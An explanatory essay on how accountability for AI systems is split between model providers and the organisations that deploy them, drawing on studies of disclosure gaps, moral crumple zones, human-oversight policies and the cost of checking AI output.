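In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a Microsoft-funded study, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) accept that regulators must treat the organisation using an AI system as the main responsible party. That organisation cannot control everything the system does, but it governs the service in which the system acts on its behalf. A bank, for example, decides whether its AI assistant may draft refusals, which files it can open and when to switch it off.

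*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that a model may appear fair in one use and harm people in another, depending on whom it affects and how an organisation builds it into its decisions. For example, a preference for unbroken employment records may matter little when a model sorts applications from school leavers but could shut out many mothers when it sorts applications for management jobs, and a provider cannot run a separate test for every vacancy.

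Customers also employ the reviewers. OpenAI cannot give the bank's loan officers more time per file or move a tired one to other work. The bank gains when the assistant saves labour, so it has a reason to skimp on review unless it also bears the cost of the errors.

Anthropic calls its customers a second line of defence and expects them to hold it accountable when its safety features fail. This works only if customers can recognise such failures and have enough influence to get them fixed.

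### What customers cannot see or repair

Reed and colleagues draw on Fraser and Suzor's argument that an organisation can coherently be held accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. In an AI supply chain, knowledge is divided between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the customer, who knows how the model will be used. A duty to disclose would help customers learn of risks that a supplier keeps confidential, but not of risks that the supplier hasn't noticed or that arise only when several companies' components work together.

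*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines what information the EU AI Act gives a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model. The model's developer must give the company general information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Regulators can get much more, including a detailed account of the training and the reasons for the main design choices. But the company must prove that the tool complies with the Act.

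The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers largely keeps this division. The Act provides for template contract terms that would help weaker parties negotiate the written agreements it requires with their suppliers. Punzi and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had not yet published any of these terms.

The company can still run some tests from outside, such as deleting six years of shop management from a CV to see whether the score falls. With a closed model, it cannot examine the internal calculations that produced the score. This may also hurt the job applicant. The Act will give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements, and the employer will have to provide it even if its suppliers have told it little.

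Public disclosure does not fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though both the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Developers often published test results without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a bank cannot tell whether a model scored well partly because the test questions were in its training data.

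IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies choose this much secrecy and that the technology does not require it. Companies that sell mainly to businesses generally scored higher. The index measures only public information, and a large bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

The customer also has limited control. The bank can change its instructions, add filters, switch suppliers or stop using the system, but it cannot correct a fault inside a closed model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who lacked practical control.

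### Are deployers ready?

A memorandum from OMB, the White House's budget office, gave American federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to test and oversee their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies about their compliance. Some, including NASA and the Departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use may correct a mistake, but it can also remove the duty to test and oversee the AI without reducing the risk.

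These agencies had a year's notice and a common set of instructions. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with less money, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to build the same safeguards.

Evidence on private companies is weaker. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) draws on public information about nearly 3,000 companies. It found that 44% had an AI strategy but only 10% publicly committed to a governance framework, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments, though some of those companies may assess their systems without disclosing it.

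Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, describes what a consultant found at about a dozen organisations. Staff who were asked to list their AI systems would name three or four, and then someone from human resources would mention a screening tool on trial. When asked who oversaw a system, teams often pointed to an organisation chart. They had not named a reviewer or decided when that person should intervene. Many had assumed the supplier's documents would cover their own duties.

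A dozen clients of one consultant may not be typical. Even if they are, moving the duty to providers would not solve this problem, because OpenAI cannot keep a list of the tools a retailer's staff have started using. Customers who can't do this work need help with it, or should not use AI for decisions that require it.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Customers can pass the burden to their own staff. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

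One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators mistakenly shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

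In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency but was looking down. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges, and the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

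Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after its software wrongly indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry.

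A loan officer is more exposed to blame than those technicians were. If she approves a refusal based on the wrong income while the payslip is on her desk, the mistake looks like hers, even if the bank gave her barely a minute per file. The bank can protect its officers by recording how many files it assigned them and what the screen showed, so that an investigator can see whether a careful person would have caught the error.

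Elish writes about how the public blames individual operators, not about legal liability. Her argument fits the loan officer better than the bank, which chose the system, profits from it and sets the workload. A small charity that buys a finished tool on standard terms is somewhere in between.

### Can oversight rules protect a bad system?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies, which assumed that people could oversee algorithms, although most research suggested they could not do so reliably. This assumption lets an agency adopt a system that nobody would otherwise trust, and lets its leaders take credit when the system works and blame front-line staff when it fails.

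In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed the investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

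Green finds a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be good enough to justify those changes.

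#### Green's remedy

Green would require an agency to justify the whole arrangement before using it. Some uses would be banned outright, and he gives police facial recognition as a candidate. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
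|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Researchers would start with quick, inexpensive laboratory studies of members of the public using the algorithm, then study the professionals who would use it at work. The agency would adopt the system only if these experiments suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could oversee it. It would also publish its case, obtain approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring reviewers afterwards.

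The bank could apply most of this. It needs little discretion to apply its twelve-month rule but a lot to judge a plea of financial hardship. Before launch, it could plant errors in files and measure whether officers improve the results. It has no body like a city council to approve its plan, but a financial regulator could do so for the riskiest uses.

#### What imperfect review still offers

Defenders of oversight can reply that an unreliable reviewer can still be useful. An officer who misses some wrong refusals still helps the applicants whose letters she corrects, provided she doesn't make too many other letters worse. Green would answer that the bank has to measure her effect before it relies on her. The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which radiologists using AI found more cancers, is the kind of evidence he asks for.

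Review also lets people contest a decision. When an applicant complains that the bank has misread her contract, she tells the officer where to look and may supply a missing page. Spending twenty minutes on that one contract is much easier than finding the few wrong letters among 200. Low detection rates in routine checks are therefore no reason to abolish appeals. But appeals help only those who suspect an error and have the time to pursue it.

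A named reviewer can also make an organisation more accountable if she can reverse the decision and records her reasons. If neither is true, putting her name on the letter only gives the bank someone to blame.

Green accepts that better methods could improve reviewers' work, and he would not simply remove reviewers. But he argues that even perfect review could not justify an unjust use of a system. For example, a facial recognition system that never made a mistake could still subject a whole city to surveillance.

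### Does proper checking use up the time saved?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes a different objection, using policing as an example. An older, narrow AI system might produce a risk score with a known error rate, and an officer would add facts the system lacked. A general-purpose model can write the whole analysis. To find an error in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out, and in either case the AI has saved little. Relins and Birks conclude that for many such tasks, an organisation cannot have both the promised savings and meaningful oversight.

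Whether this is true of a particular task depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Let *D* be the time a person needs to do the task, *C* the time needed to check the AI's version properly, and *r* the share of outputs that the person has to redo from scratch. Then:

time saved per case = *D* − *C* − *rD*

The times below are illustrative and assume that 5% of outputs need redoing:

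| Task | Doing it | Checking it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter about a decision already made | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | About 11 minutes |
| Finding a court decision that supports a point | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Summarising a long case file | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 7 minutes |

The first two tasks are counterexamples to the policing argument. A lawyer can open a cited judgment and look for the quotation without repeating the search that found it. The lawyers whom courts fined for invented citations had skipped this quick check. Similarly, an officer can compare the bank's answers about fixed-term contracts with a written rule.

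The third task supports the argument. An officer can quickly compare each statement in a summary with the file, but she has to read the file to find what the summary leaves out. If 20% of the summaries needed redoing, checking would take two minutes more per case than working without AI. An organisation that spends five minutes on each summary will report a large time saving, but most of it comes from not checking for omissions.

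Software is a harder case, because developers can run thousands of automatic tests at almost no cost. This kind of checking works when the tests cover nearly everything that matters. Relins and Birks cite research by Rein, who found that AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. The conversion of Bun to another programming language went better, partly because an extensive test suite already described what the program should do.

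Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. A summary of a police report may look like routine administration until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries has the same weakness. An organisation could reduce the risk by labelling unchecked summaries and requiring staff to open the original before they make a serious decision.

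They recommend using narrow tools where possible and pausing operational police use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about each task. The case for waiting is strong for summaries of evidence, where omissions are hard to find. But a pause on every use would also stop officers from using AI for tasks where they can check the output in seconds.

### Other ways to divide the duties

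Each alternative to the present division deals with a different failure:

| Change | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More testing by providers | Thousands of customers look separately for the same fault, or nobody looks | Slower releases and higher prices |
| Duties to share information | Customers do not know the model's weaknesses | Loss of trade secrets, and paperwork that small customers may not understand |
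| Independent audits | Companies judge their own systems | Scarce experts, and repeated audits as models change |
| Joint liability | An injured person cannot recover from the company at fault | Higher prices, and careful customers may pay for careless ones |
| Barring some uses | Organisations use review to excuse systems that nobody can oversee | Loss of the benefits, including for people whom human decisions treat worse |

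Providers should do the tests that every customer would otherwise repeat. If 1,000 retailers each spent ten hours testing the same model for bias against older applicants, they would spend 10,000 hours in total, while the provider could run one much larger test in a fraction of that time. Each retailer would still need to test its own instructions, since telling the model to look for "up-to-date retail skills" could introduce a bias that the provider's test did not find.

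A duty on the customer can strengthen its position when it negotiates with a supplier over sharing information, and financial regulation offers a precedent. Reed and colleagues describe British rules under which a financial firm that outsources a service must ensure the supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. But Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about agents, whose actions are hard to predict, and a small retailer has no financial regulator to back its demands.

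Britain can also supervise some suppliers directly. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess itself every year, rehearse incidents and undergo an annual review by the regulator. Reed and colleagues think the major model developers will become candidates as banks come to depend on them. But the regime is meant to prevent widespread disruption, so regulators might never examine a model that wrongly refuses a few loans a week. Foreign governments may also object to British supervision of their companies, and dozens of countries could impose conflicting rules.

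An auditor would need the power to audit a model more than once. Relins and Birks point out that approval of one version of a model provides no evidence about the next, and they want a regulator that can suspend permission when the evidence no longer applies. They acknowledge that no country has a body with all the powers and expertise they propose.

Joint liability would let an injured person claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the bill. Suppose a court awards rejected job candidates £600,000 and finds the retailer 60% responsible and its software supplier 40%. If each owed only its own share and the retailer went bankrupt, the candidates would get £240,000. Under joint liability, they could collect the full £600,000 from the supplier. The supplier would then have a strong reason to check how its customers work, but might refuse to serve small firms that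 could leave it to pay the full award. Legislators would also have to limit indemnities, or the supplier could use its contract to shift the cost back to a solvent customer.

A ban makes sense where neither individual review nor monitoring of overall results can control a serious risk. For example, a lending system might treat women slightly more harshly than men. The bank can detect this by comparing thousands of decisions, though not by having an officer sign each file, so this risk alone does not justify a ban.

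Customers should keep the duties that depend on their own rules, staff and records. The law should require providers to test their models for hidden faults and disclose what they find, so that customers do not have to discover those faults by themselves. If the bank cannot get that information, or cannot afford enough officers to check the assistant's work, it can still answer enquiries and decide loans without AI. If it uses the assistant anyway, it chooses to take a risk that also falls on applicants, who did not choose it.
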